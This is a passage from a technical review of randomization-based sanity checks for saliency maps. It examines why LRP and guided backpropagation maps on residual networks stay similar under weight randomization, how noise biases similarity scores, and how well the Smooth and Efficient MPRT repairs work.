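SplitLRP clearly fails, with a rank correlation of at least 0.999 at all three layers, including layer 26, close to the end of the convolutional part. Deconvolution, a predecessor of guided backpropagation that also deletes negative backward signals, fails just as badly. This result fits the theory of Nie and colleagues, who showed that deconvolution recovers the image if the network has max-pooling, as VGG-16 does.

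Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to exploding gradients, which make changes in the last layers insignificant by comparison. Gradients explode in the rewritten network because its weights are all non-negative and nothing cancels, so their explanation and the narrowing cone have the same cause. But the cone explains more of the table, because if the upper layers can only rescale the map, the two scores that ignore magnitude should stay near 1, while SSIM, which responds to magnitude unless the maps are rescaled first, can fall.

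The SSIM column is misleading on its own because it makes SplitLRP appear more sensitive than DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. SSIM separated the failing methods well in the experiments of Sixt and colleagues, but they had rescaled the maps and allowed for flipped signs. The gradient's rank correlation of 0.416 also needs caution because Captum, the software library behind this baseline, returns absolute gradients by default, so the comparison for that method was probably unsigned.

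The same paper introduces SplitGrad and SplitCAM, which use gradients of the rewritten network with a correction that keeps them from exploding. Zimmermann and Loho write that both are far more sensitive to randomization than all the baselines, particularly by rank correlation and SSIM. Their results support this only for SSIM, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.32. Rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.73, no better than integrated gradients at the low end. Histogram scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, about twice DeepLIFT's.

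## Why randomizing a residual network changes its maps less

A randomization test is easiest to interpret when the random weights destroy the model's behavior. Randomizing one layer of a residual network often doesn't do this, because skip connections carry much of the signal past that layer. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a faithful map should then stay partly the same. If so, LRP and guided backpropagation maps are stable partly because of the network rather than the methods. Five of the paper's six authors also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP.

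On ResNet-50 and two other convolutional networks, cascading randomization changed guided backpropagation maps less than maps from the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat those three methods in an occlusion test. This is surprising if the guided backpropagation and LRP maps ignore the weights, but less so if they simply find the object, since covering the object usually lowers the score of its class.

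### One random convolution in ResNet-34

ResNet-34 has 16 residual blocks in four stages. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution at a time, the second in the third block of each stage, and plotted the 1,000 class scores before and after for three ImageNet images. The old and new scores remained significantly correlated, so the network was still computing much the same function.

Earlier work on residual networks makes this unsurprising. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained networks. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing a block from a 110-layer residual network barely changed its accuracy, except for a modest effect at the blocks that reduce spatial resolution.

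Their explanation is that a signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with $n$ blocks contains $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. In the 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, most of the gradient during training came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, which pass through about 5 to 17 blocks. If every block is equally likely to be on such a path, each one is on about 9% to 31% of them. A gradient map should therefore also keep a good part of its structure when one block changes.

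Randomizing a block differs from deleting it because random weights add a new signal as well as removing the old one. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) tested randomization on single layers and blocks. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, many residual blocks could be randomized with little loss of accuracy, but the final dense layer could not. On ImageNet, a harder task, many blocks of smaller networks such as ResNet-18 were also sensitive to randomization. ResNet-34 is only somewhat larger, so the correlation in its class scores probably varies a lot from block to block.

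Binder and colleagues then compared LRP maps for the correct class before and after randomizing a convolution in the last block, and the map barely changed. They used LRP to separate the relevance that travels through the skip connection from that through the weighted branch. The skip part was practically unchanged, while the branch part changed strongly but was weaker and made little difference to the total.

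The class scores are better evidence than the maps here, because the maps alone can't show whether the method is faithful or insensitive. The experiment used the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. That rule converges on ResNet-50, so it might have returned a similar map even if the scores had changed completely.

### The part that does not depend on the random weights

The argument behind the experiment applies to more methods than LRP. Let $h$ be the input to a residual block and $g_\theta(h)$ the output of its weighted branch, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that the tester randomizes. Suppose that the layers above the block behave like a linear function $T$ near this input. The class score is then

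$$S(x) = T\big(h+g_\theta(h)\big) = \underbrace{T\,h}_{B(x)} + \underbrace{T\,g_\theta(h)}_{A(x;\,\theta)} .$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights. If an attribution method $E$ is linear, meaning that the map of a sum is the sum of the maps, then

$$E\{S\} = E\{B\} + E\{A\},$$

and $E\{B\}$ stays the same whatever the random weights are. The gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients are linear in this sense because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Guided backpropagation generally is not, because it deletes negative signals after adding up the paths.

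A three-pixel example shows the effect. All three pixels have the value 1, so the gradient and gradient-times-input coincide, and the numbers are invented.

| Part of the map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 8 | 4 | −6 | 6 |
| Branch, trained | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Branch, random | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Whole map, trained | 9 | 3 | −4 | 8 |
| Whole map, random | 6 | 5 | −7 | 4 |

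The signed rank correlation is −0.5 between the two branch maps and 1 between the two whole maps. When absolute values are compared, the correlation between the whole maps is 0.5. The whole maps should be similar, because the model still computes most of its score in the same way. Binder and colleagues conclude that a method could score better on such a test only by becoming less faithful, for instance by adding noise or leaving out the skip part.

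The weak point is the assumption that $T$ stays fixed, because randomizing the branch can switch ReLUs above it on or off, which changes $T$ and therefore $B$. In the last block of ResNet-34, only one ReLU, an averaging step and the dense layer follow the branch, so the approximation should be good. After the first block there are about 30 more layers of ReLUs, so the approximation is much less certain there.

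### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

Two further effects don't require skip connections. They arise because randomizing layers from the top down leaves the lower layers with their trained weights until late in the test.

Write the partly randomized model as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the trained lower layers and $g$ the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to pixel $i$, the chain rule gives

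$$\frac{\partial\, g(\phi(x))}{\partial x_i}=\sum_k \frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi_k}\,\frac{\partial \phi_k}{\partial x_i}=0$$

for every $g$, trained or random. A faithful map should give that pixel a score of about zero both times, and these shared zeros raise the similarity.

Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16, which has no skip connections. They kept the network up to layer 12, randomized everything above it with five seeds, and computed LRP maps for images of a tench, a golf ball and a church. The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers, the flagstick and the ball stood out before and after randomization, while the lake surface, the skin and the grass stayed irrelevant. When they explained the sum of the activations at layer 12 instead of a class score, the lake and the grass were already faint in the resulting maps.

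This explains the shared dark regions but little of the similarity in the bright ones. A random $g$ can reorder the scores of the pixels that $\phi$ responds to and reverse their signs. The LRP rules in this experiment also favored positive contributions in the convolutional layers, most strongly where the parameter $\gamma$ was 1. For both reasons, the pictures don't show how much of the similarity in the bright regions is unavoidable even for a faithful method.

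### Why strongly activated regions stay prominent

The second effect concerns the bright regions. A random unit multiplies each activation by a random weight, so a large activation usually contributes more than a small one.

Binder and colleagues state this as a theorem about a single unit. Take a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, with every large activation at least $K$ times as big as every small one. Draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The summed contributions of the two sets, $V_L$ and $V_S$, are then normal variables with mean zero, and their ratio $V_S/V_L$ follows a Cauchy distribution. The width of that distribution is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is at most $\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}\,/K$. Given that the large activations contribute a positive amount, this leads to

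$$P\big(V_S \ge V_L \mid V_L>0\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}\right).$$

The paper states the theorem as an equality and doesn't spell out the condition on $V_L$, but its proof yields this upper bound.

For sets of equal size and $K=5$, the bound is $\arctan(0.2)/\pi$, or about 6.3%. Many small activations can add up, so the bound rises to 12.1% when there are four times as many small activations as large ones, and to 25% when there are 25 times as many. But a heatmap shows brightness per pixel, so the average contribution may be the better comparison. For averages, the ratio under the square root is inverted, so four times as many small activations give a bound of 3.2%.

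Binder and colleagues checked whether trained networks have such uneven activations by measuring them in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The resulting bounds were fairly low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero.

For gradient-times-input and the alpha-beta rule, the input that contributes more to an active unit also receives more of the unit's attribution. This isn't true of the plain gradient, which passes back the weight without multiplying it by the activation. Randomization should therefore change gradient maps more than LRP maps, which matches the test results. But the theorem covers one unit, and its extension to a whole network is based on pictures like those from VGG-16.

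Under the theorem, randomization also preserves the sizes of contributions but not their signs. The large activations contribute a negative amount half of the time. For equal numbers of small and large activations and $K=5$, the small ones contribute more in absolute value with a probability of at most 12.6%. The same regions therefore stay prominent in an absolute heatmap, though their signs may flip in a signed one. Binder and colleagues agree that the test misjudges methods most when it uses absolute scores.

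### When the cascade reaches more layers

The skip argument is strongest for single-layer randomization. Cascading randomization starts with the dense layer, which has no skip connection, so $T$ becomes random at the first step and $B=T\,h$ is no longer fixed.

Suppose the skip part in the example consists of two trained features with the maps $(8,1,0)$ and $(0,3,-6)$, which the dense layer adds up to $(8,4,-6)$. If a random dense layer weights them by −1 and 0.5, the sum becomes $(-8,0.5,-3)$. The signed rank correlation between the two sums is −0.5, while the rank correlation between their absolute values is 1. The skip connection still carries the same features to the top, but the random dense layer changes the sign and size of each feature's contribution.

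Randomizing many blocks also does more damage than randomizing one. Zhang and colleagues found that blocks that could be randomized individually without much damage generally could not be randomized together, although the network could spare up to about half of its layers if they were chosen carefully. Adebayo and colleagues found that single-layer and cascading results agreed, but their largest example, Inception v3, has no skip connections of this kind, and there is no reason to expect the same agreement on a residual network.

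Complete randomization removes most of the reasons for the maps to stay similar. No trained branch or features remain, so the fixed term $B$ disappears. The irrelevance argument would apply only to pixels that even the random network ignores. Large activations can still dominate, but they now come from the image and the random filters. *Fixing What Is Broken* (2024) therefore proposes randomizing all layers at once, or at least starting from the bottom. It also names skip connections as a reason the top-down order suits residual networks badly.

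Even a completely random network can produce a map that resembles the trained network's. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the feature grids of the last convolutional layer in ResNet-50 and drew a box around the region with above-average activation. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Trained | Random |
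|---|---|---|
| Sum of all feature grids | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| Grids weighted by the class (CAM) | 52.9% | 33.8% |

Guessing the whole image as the box also scores fairly well on these datasets, so the gap between the rows is more informative than the 48.2% itself. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, weights the grids by the dense layer's weights for the class, and its score drops much more when those weights are random.

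The random network reached 50.8% without skip connections, so they don't cause its success. Cao and Wu suspect that it succeeds because ReLUs switch off in smooth background regions. Accuracy fell when they used other functions such as arctan. But it reached 51.0% with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU that never outputs exactly zero, so exact zeros can't be the whole explanation.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found a smaller version of the same effect on ResNet-34. Maps from a completely random network did slightly better than random noise in a deletion test, a form of occlusion test. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) gives a cleaner comparison of partial and complete randomization, using a camera-based object detector in which a ResNet feeds a transformer. When only the transformer had random weights, the maps were very noisy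 but still highlighted some relevant objects. When the ResNet was random too, the maps were meaningless.

### Other randomization results on residual networks

Methods without a modified backward rule do produce different maps when a residual network is randomized. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) compute attributions for wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients describe the detail of an image at a given place and scale. They tested two versions on ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images. The correlation with the original map fell significantly as the randomization proceeded, but it fell less for the version based on integrated gradients than for the one based on SmoothGrad.

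Kasmi and colleagues attribute the difference to a known tendency of neural networks, even random ones, to favor coarse scales. The input multiplier could explain it more simply. Their integrated gradients version multiplies the averaged gradients by the wavelet coefficients, which in photographs are usually largest at coarse scales, while the SmoothGrad version has no multiplier.

It is unclear in which order this test randomized the layers. The paper describes a cascade from the top down but lists the layers from the first convolution to the dense layer. If the test ran from the bottom up, it destroyed the trained features at the start, so the irrelevance and activation arguments would hardly apply.

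The size of the random weights also matters, because it determines how large a random branch's output is relative to the skip connection's. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) randomized ResNet-50 using weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Binder and colleagues used a common initialization that scales the weights to the layer. For a layer with 4,608 inputs, as in the last stage of ResNet-50, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.02. Using 0.1 instead makes that layer's output nearly five times as large, unless a later normalization step corrects for it. The same cascading randomization of the same network can therefore preserve quite different shares of the original signal.

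LRP also needs a rule for dividing relevance where a skip connection and a branch meet. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) compares an even split with a split in proportion to the two contributions. If a unit receives 6 from the skip connection and 2 from the branch, the proportional rule sends three quarters of the relevance through the skip connection, while the even rule sends half. How much of the map a random branch can directly affect therefore depends on the rule as well as the network.

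Skip connections that split relevance evenly also slow the convergence of positive-only LRP rules a great deal in the earlier two-unit example, but don't prevent it. Without skip connections, each layer multiplied the difference between two class maps by 0.3. If half of the relevance bypasses the layer, the factor becomes $0.5+0.5\times0.3=0.65$. After 16 blocks, the difference is about 0.001 of its original size, compared with $4\times10^{-9}$ without skip connections.

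### Keeping the test as a yes-or-no check

Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test, that changing a model's weights should change its predictions and, in turn, the explanation. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. In the final version of their paper, they recommend using the similarity score only as a binary test for whether randomization has an effect. Zimmermann and Loho cite these criticisms and describe their own randomization test as a complementary diagnostic.

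A second reason not to rank methods is that noise in a map also lowers its similarity score. Binder and colleagues suggest two possible fixes, scoring only the pixels that the trained lower layers respond to and excluding whatever passes through the skip connections. They concede that such fixes have to be tailored to each architecture, so the test would no longer be universal.

A yes-or-no check still needs a standard for what counts as a change, since almost every map changes a little. One reasonable standard is the change in the class scores. If the scores before and after randomization are strongly correlated, as in the ResNet-34 experiment, a similar map is no reason to reject a method. Randomizing the dense layer is a much stricter test, because it doesn't preserve the old class scores. Even then, the z-plus and guided backpropagation maps that Sixt and colleagues computed on ResNet-50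 stayed almost the same. The trained features in the layers below the dense layer can explain why such maps remain dark or bright in the same regions, but not why they match almost exactly.

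## How noise in a map affects its score, and the repaired tests

Two maps of unrelated noise have a similarity near zero, whatever their networks compute. Adebayo and colleagues used this fact in 2018 to calibrate their scores. A noisy attribution method can therefore get a low similarity score, and appear to pass the test, because of its noise rather than its sensitivity to the weights. Binder and colleagues showed that the usual similarity scores don't distinguish between these two causes. Two repaired versions of the test are meant to correct for this, and one of them changes the ranking of the methods considerably.

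### Why noise lowers the score

SSIM multiplies a factor that compares the means of two patches, $A$ and $B$, by a factor that compares their variation. The second factor is $2\sigma_{AB}+c_2$ divided by $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2$. Only this factor contains the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, which measures whether the two patches rise and fall together. Theorem 1 of Binder and colleagues holds the patch means fixed and assumes that the expected covariance is not negative. The expected absolute SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

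$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}.$$

With zero covariance, the second factor equals this bound. The first factor never exceeds 1, because $2\mu_A\mu_B$ in its numerator is at most $\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$ in its denominator. Independent noise has zero covariance, so under these conditions no method can beat it.

The table's example is an invented method that ignores the weights, so its four-pixel patch is the same before and after randomization. The second row adds different noise to each copy of the patch, and the third row contains only the noise. Every patch has a mean of 5, and the scores leave out the small constants.

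| Patch | Before | After | Variance of each | Covariance | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | (6, 6, 4, 4) | (6, 6, 4, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Structure and noise | (8, 4, 6, 2) | (8, 4, 2, 6) | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise only | (7, 3, 7, 3) | (7, 3, 3, 7) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row looks like a pass, although the method still doesn't use the weights. If the structure has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $n$, the noise multiplies the similarity by $v/(v+n)$, which is 1/5 here.

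The bound is low only where values vary within the patches. In a nearly flat patch, the variances are small compared with $c_2$, so the bound is close to 1. The theorem is therefore compatible with the high SSIM of Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

Switching to another score doesn't help. Binder and colleagues prove the same result for the rank correlation, and a corresponding one for the mean squared difference between maps rescaled to a mean square of 1. They prefer this rescaling to dividing by the largest value, which varies a lot from one noisy map to the next. For maps with a mean near zero, the squared difference between two unrelated maps is 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in the experiments. But a noiseless method that responded perfectly to randomization could also reach 2, so we can't tell from this score how much of the difference is noise.

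### Where the noise comes from

"Noise" in a gradient map means that the entries jump from pixel to pixel, and from one input to a nearly identical one, in a way that has little to do with the prediction. The map is still deterministic, because the same network and image always give the same gradient. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, describe the gradients of standard networks as shattering toward white noise as depth grows. Gradient-times-input inherits this noise, while the averaging in integrated gradients and SmoothGrad removes some of it.

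Myana and colleagues estimated the noise in a map by applying a small filter that cancels smooth changes and computing the variance of the rest. The noise variance of integrated gradients was about 3,500 times that of SmoothGrad on ResNet-101 and about 110 times on a vision transformer. These ratios are only a rough guide to how the methods will score on the randomization test, because the estimate depends on the overall size of a map's values. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, which copies fine texture from the photograph into the map, and the filter would count that texture as noise.

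Guided backpropagation and z-plus LRP produce much less noisy maps than the gradient, and they also fail the randomization tests most clearly. Noise is therefore a serious alternative explanation for why some methods pass and others fail.

### Worse under randomization, better under occlusion

Binder and colleagues started from the observation that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly in randomization tests but beat the gradient methods in occlusion tests. They ran both tests on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with three convolutional networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (which passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block) and the compact EfficientNet-B0. They scored the cascade with SSIM.

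Their occlusion test leaves the network alone and changes the image:

1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
2. Find the 30 square regions with the highest average attribution. The squares are 8 pixels wide in one version of the test and 15 in the other.
3. Replace these regions one after another with the same regions of the blurred copy, starting with the highest-scored.
4. Record how fast the predicted probability falls.

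In the occlusion test, a map is considered better if the network's score falls faster. Binder and colleagues conclude from the disagreement between the two tests that the similarity score is a poor measure of quality. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the methods that failed are sound. Occlusion rewards any map that finds the object, even one from a segmentation program that doesn't use the network's weights. The randomization test would fail such a program. A z-plus map that is practically the same for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" can also do well under occlusion if it covers both animals.

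Occlusion has further limits, some of which Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A partly blurred image is unlike anything in the training data, and the result depends on how regions are covered. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite-image classifiers, rated one occlusion metric from 0 to 1 on whether its scores held steady under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The rating was 0.75 when the test removed the least important regions first and filled them with the mean value. Removing the most important regions first lowered it to 0.64, and filling them with black instead of the mean lowered it to 0.61. Redundancy is also a problem, because if forest covers the whole image, covering a few patches of it barely changes the prediction, even when the map is correct.

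### Smooth MPRT

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the weight randomization test, which they call the "model parameter randomisation test" (MPRT). Weber and another of the four authors had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.

Smooth MPRT removes noise from the maps before comparing them:

1. Make $N$ copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
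2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network, and average the maps.
3. Randomize some layers and do the same with the altered network.
4. Compare the two averages, in these experiments with SSIM.

In the four-pixel example, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would cut the noise variance from 4 to 0.08. This would raise the similarity from 0.2 to $1/1.08$, or about 0.93, and reveal the method's failure.

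Hedström and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images and seven attribution methods. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies and recommend 50, since the results changed little beyond that. Averaging strongly increased the SSIM of gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad and the absolute gradient, so these methods looked less sensitive than before. It barely affected guided backpropagation and z-plus LRP.

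This confirms the direction of the bias that Theorem 1 predicts, but the gap between methods shrank only slightly. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging over 50 copies removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only a small part of that gap.

SmoothGrad's large increase is surprising because the method already averages over 20 noisy copies of the image. A likely reason is that Hedström and colleagues took absolute values for SmoothGrad, as they did for the absolute gradient. Signed noise averages out to zero, but its absolute values average out to the noise's typical size at each pixel, which can depend on the image and the architecture even when the weights are random. Two such averages can then look alike for much the same reason that absolute heatmaps of integrated gradients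 do.

The repair also changes what the test measures, because averaging gradient maps over noisy inputs turns the gradient into SmoothGrad. The result no longer describes the map a user of the plain gradient would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing noise before the evaluation may bias it, and that the test makes SmoothGrad harder to distinguish from the gradient. The repaired test also requires about 50 times as many map computations.

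### Efficient MPRT

The second repair measures how disordered each map is, instead of comparing the two maps directly. It assumes that a fully random network has less to explain, so its map should be more disordered than the trained network's.

1. Compute the trained network's map and sort its values into $B$ bins. The experiments used 100.
2. Let $p_b$ be the share of pixels in bin $b$, and compute the entropy $\xi=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$. It is zero if all pixels fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly over all bins.
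3. Randomize every layer, compute the map again and take its entropy $\hat\xi$.
4. The score is the relative increase,

$$q=\frac{\hat\xi-\xi}{\xi}.$$

For example, suppose the trained network's 16-pixel map has 12, 2, 1 and 1 pixels in four bins, which gives an entropy of 1.19 bits. If the random network's map has four pixels in each bin, its entropy is 2 bits and the score is about 0.69. A map of pure noise has high entropy for both networks, so it correctly scores near zero.

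The test needs only two maps per image. It also avoids partly random networks, in which skip connections and trained lower layers preserve some of the signal. Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten attribution methods and a control that returns random values. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

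The order of the methods changed considerably. Guided backpropagation, near the bottom in the 2018 tests, moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all four tasks. The random control consistently ranked lower than under the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings epsilon-rule LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins.

Two features of the formula may explain why the ranking places Grad-CAM below random numbers. First, the entropy ignores where the values are. In the earlier two-cell example, randomizing the last layer changed the Grad-CAM map from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The highlighted region moved completely, but both maps have the same entropy, so the score is zero. Second, an empty map has zero entropy. If the random weights had produced one, the score would have been −1, the worst possible.

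The other problem is that dividing by the starting entropy favors clean maps. With 100 bins, the entropy can't exceed 6.64 bits, so a noisy map that starts at 6 bits can score at most 0.11, while a clean map that starts at 2 bits can score up to 2.32. Hedström and colleagues regard this division as a strength because it scores each method relative to its own complexity. But it seems to replace a bias toward noisy methods with one against them, which may partly explain why guided backpropagation moved up.

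To compare the tests themselves, they used the same kind of reliability rating as the satellite study. They rated each test on four tasks with four groups of attribution methods, which gives 16 comparisons. Efficient MPRT came first in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven. The averages show where the gain came from:

| Average reliability | Original MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
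| LeNet (MNIST, Fashion MNIST) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

On the ImageNet networks, the differences are smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs, so the evidence for an improvement comes mostly from two small networks. The rating also measures only consistency, so a test that consistently rewards the wrong property could still get a high rating.

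### Which end to randomize first

Smooth MPRT also randomizes the layers from the input upward instead of from the output downward. Binder and colleagues had suggested that this order might reduce one of the problems with top-down randomization, because it destroys the trained features that produce strong activations.

Hedström and colleagues used the original test to compare top-down and bottom-up randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Randomizing one layer at either end was enough to reduce accuracy to chance, about 0.1%. In the bottom-up order, the maps' SSIM fell faster for every method, and the methods differed less from one another. Guided backpropagation and z-plus LRP had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization but changed noticeably under bottom-up randomization. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly between the two orders.

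They also computed epsilon-rule maps for an intermediate layer's output and for the final output. Randomizing the first layer disturbed both sets of maps. Randomizing the last layer disturbed only the maps for the final output, and did so less than randomizing the first layer. They take this as a reason to prefer the bottom-up order, since it disrupts more of the network's computation.

For guided backpropagation and z-plus LRP, however, the bottom-up order hides the most important fault, which is that their maps do not depend on the layer that separates the classes. The pattern in these maps comes from the lower layers, so randomizing those first changes the maps at once and makes the methods look sensitive. Both orders end with the same fully random network and differ only in the intermediate steps. The top-down order is therefore the better check for dependence on the upper layers, as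 long as the map is not expected to change completely.

Randomizing one layer at a time can reveal that a layer has little effect on the map, which both cascades can miss. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains the distance between two inputs in a network's internal representation. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps was at most 0.30 at every step of both cascades. When only one layer was randomized, the correlation was about 0.1 for three of the four layers listed but 0.92 for the fourth. Either the method is insensitive to that layer or the layer has little effect on the network's output. Measuring how much the output changes when that layer is randomized would show which explanation is right.

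### Ranking methods or only passing and failing them

Binder and colleagues advise using the score only as a yes-or-no check, and the reason for doing so still applies after the two repairs. Hedström and colleagues rank the methods, but they report that the margins are small and that every method's maps change to some degree, so all of them pass a yes-or-no test. Passing is weak evidence, because the test sets no minimum for how much a map must change and guided backpropagation passes too.

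In the satellite study, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), other researchers used the new scores to rank methods. They applied Efficient MPRT to a ResNet-50 and two ResNet-18 networks, each trained on a different dataset, and ran the random-logit test, again scored with SSIM. Besides the methods already described, they tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered images, and an occlusion method, which scores a region by how much covering it lowers the output. Higher is better throughout the table, and each cell lists results for the three datasets in the same order.

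| Method | Efficient MPRT | Random-logit test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.49, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.46, 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67, 0.49, 0.46 | 0.81, 0.83, 0.71 |
| Occlusion method | 0.42, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.74, 0.82, 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.25, 0.42, 0.26 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.26, 0.23, 0.16 | 0.66, 0.72, 0.67 |
| Random values | 0.26, 0.36, 0.17 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 |

Random values score best in the SSIM-based test on all three datasets, as Theorem 1 predicts. Efficient MPRT only partly corrects this. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM score well above the random values, but LIME never does, and LRP falls slightly below them on the first dataset. Grad-CAM scores best on the first dataset, and DeepLIFT scores best on the other two.

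Smooth maps can cause the opposite error when the score is cosine similarity. If every pixel has nearly the same positive value, two maps have a cosine near 1 whatever their patterns. For instance, the maps $(1.0, 1.1)$ and $(1.1, 1.0)$ have a cosine of 0.995 but a rank correlation of −1. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this effect on 28 images after full randomization of a vision transformer. For the paper's own attribution method, the maps before and after randomization had a cosine of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163, and they shared only about as many top-scored positions as expected by chance.

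Many studies still use the original test and treat a score near zero as a pass. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a score of 0.051 for its method, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce the maps, and concludes that the maps depend on how the model works. The score alone doesn't support that conclusion, since noise would score just as low. The conclusion is more plausible because Ra-NEM's maps also changed less than those of any other method in the study when the input was slightly disturbed. Tests with the same name can also measure different things. The software library *xai_evals* (2025) offers scores called MPRT and Smooth MPRT, but describes them as measuring how much altering pixels changes the model's output.

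Control comparisons would help more than another similarity score. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting network, randomizes the weights with five different seeds. It compares the random models' maps with the trained model's maps, with one another and with the input. The comparison among random models shows how much similarity to expect when two networks share only their architecture and input.

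A control for noise would compare the same trained network's maps for two slightly different copies of an image that get the same prediction. If those maps already have a similarity of only 0.2, a similarity of 0.2 after randomization is no evidence that the method responds to the weights. This is a practical concern for integrated gradients. Myana and colleagues point out that imperceptible changes to the input can drastically alter its maps while the prediction stays the same.

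## The same methods on engineered tasks and object detectors

Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 weight-randomization tests, but it has since passed versions of them on digits with extra shapes, on an object detector and on chest X-rays. The plain gradient passed in 2018 but later failed on one of two chest X-ray datasets. The formulas of both methods stayed the same, but the task, the network or the pass mark changed, and in most cases we can work out which change mattered.

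### Tasks where a random network gives the right map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 tasks made similar maps likely for trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the strokes, but a random network may respond to them too. A faithful method could then highlight the digit for both networks, and we could learn nothing about the method from the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a milder version of this problem on ImageNet, where many photographs show one centered object that matches the label.

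They formalize the argument with a causal graph. The task $T$ influences both the images $X$ and the trained model $M$, and the map $S$ depends on $X$ and $M$. This creates an indirect link between model and map, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$. The standard way to remove such a link is to compute the effect for each task separately and then average:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(T=t\mid X=x),$$

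where $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network of the same architecture. For an edge detector, every term is zero.

In their first experiment, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognize which images were intact. An intact digit can come from this task or from ordinary digit recognition. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, the weights in the formula are 1/3 for the new task and 2/3 for digit recognition, because only half of the images in the new task are intact. Yona and Greenfeld accept the 2018 finding that the guided backpropagation difference is about zero for digit recognition. The difference was clearly visible for the new task, so the weighted sum is not zero.

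The effect of replacing the weights differs between tasks, but "confounding" may be the wrong word for this. The 2018 comparisons kept the task and the image fixed and replaced only the weights, so the task could not distort the effect they measured. The practical conclusion still holds, because a method that fails on one task may be sensitive to the model on another.

### Images with two objects

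Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which they knew the correct map. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. For the same image, a good map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did this, and they looked different for a random network.

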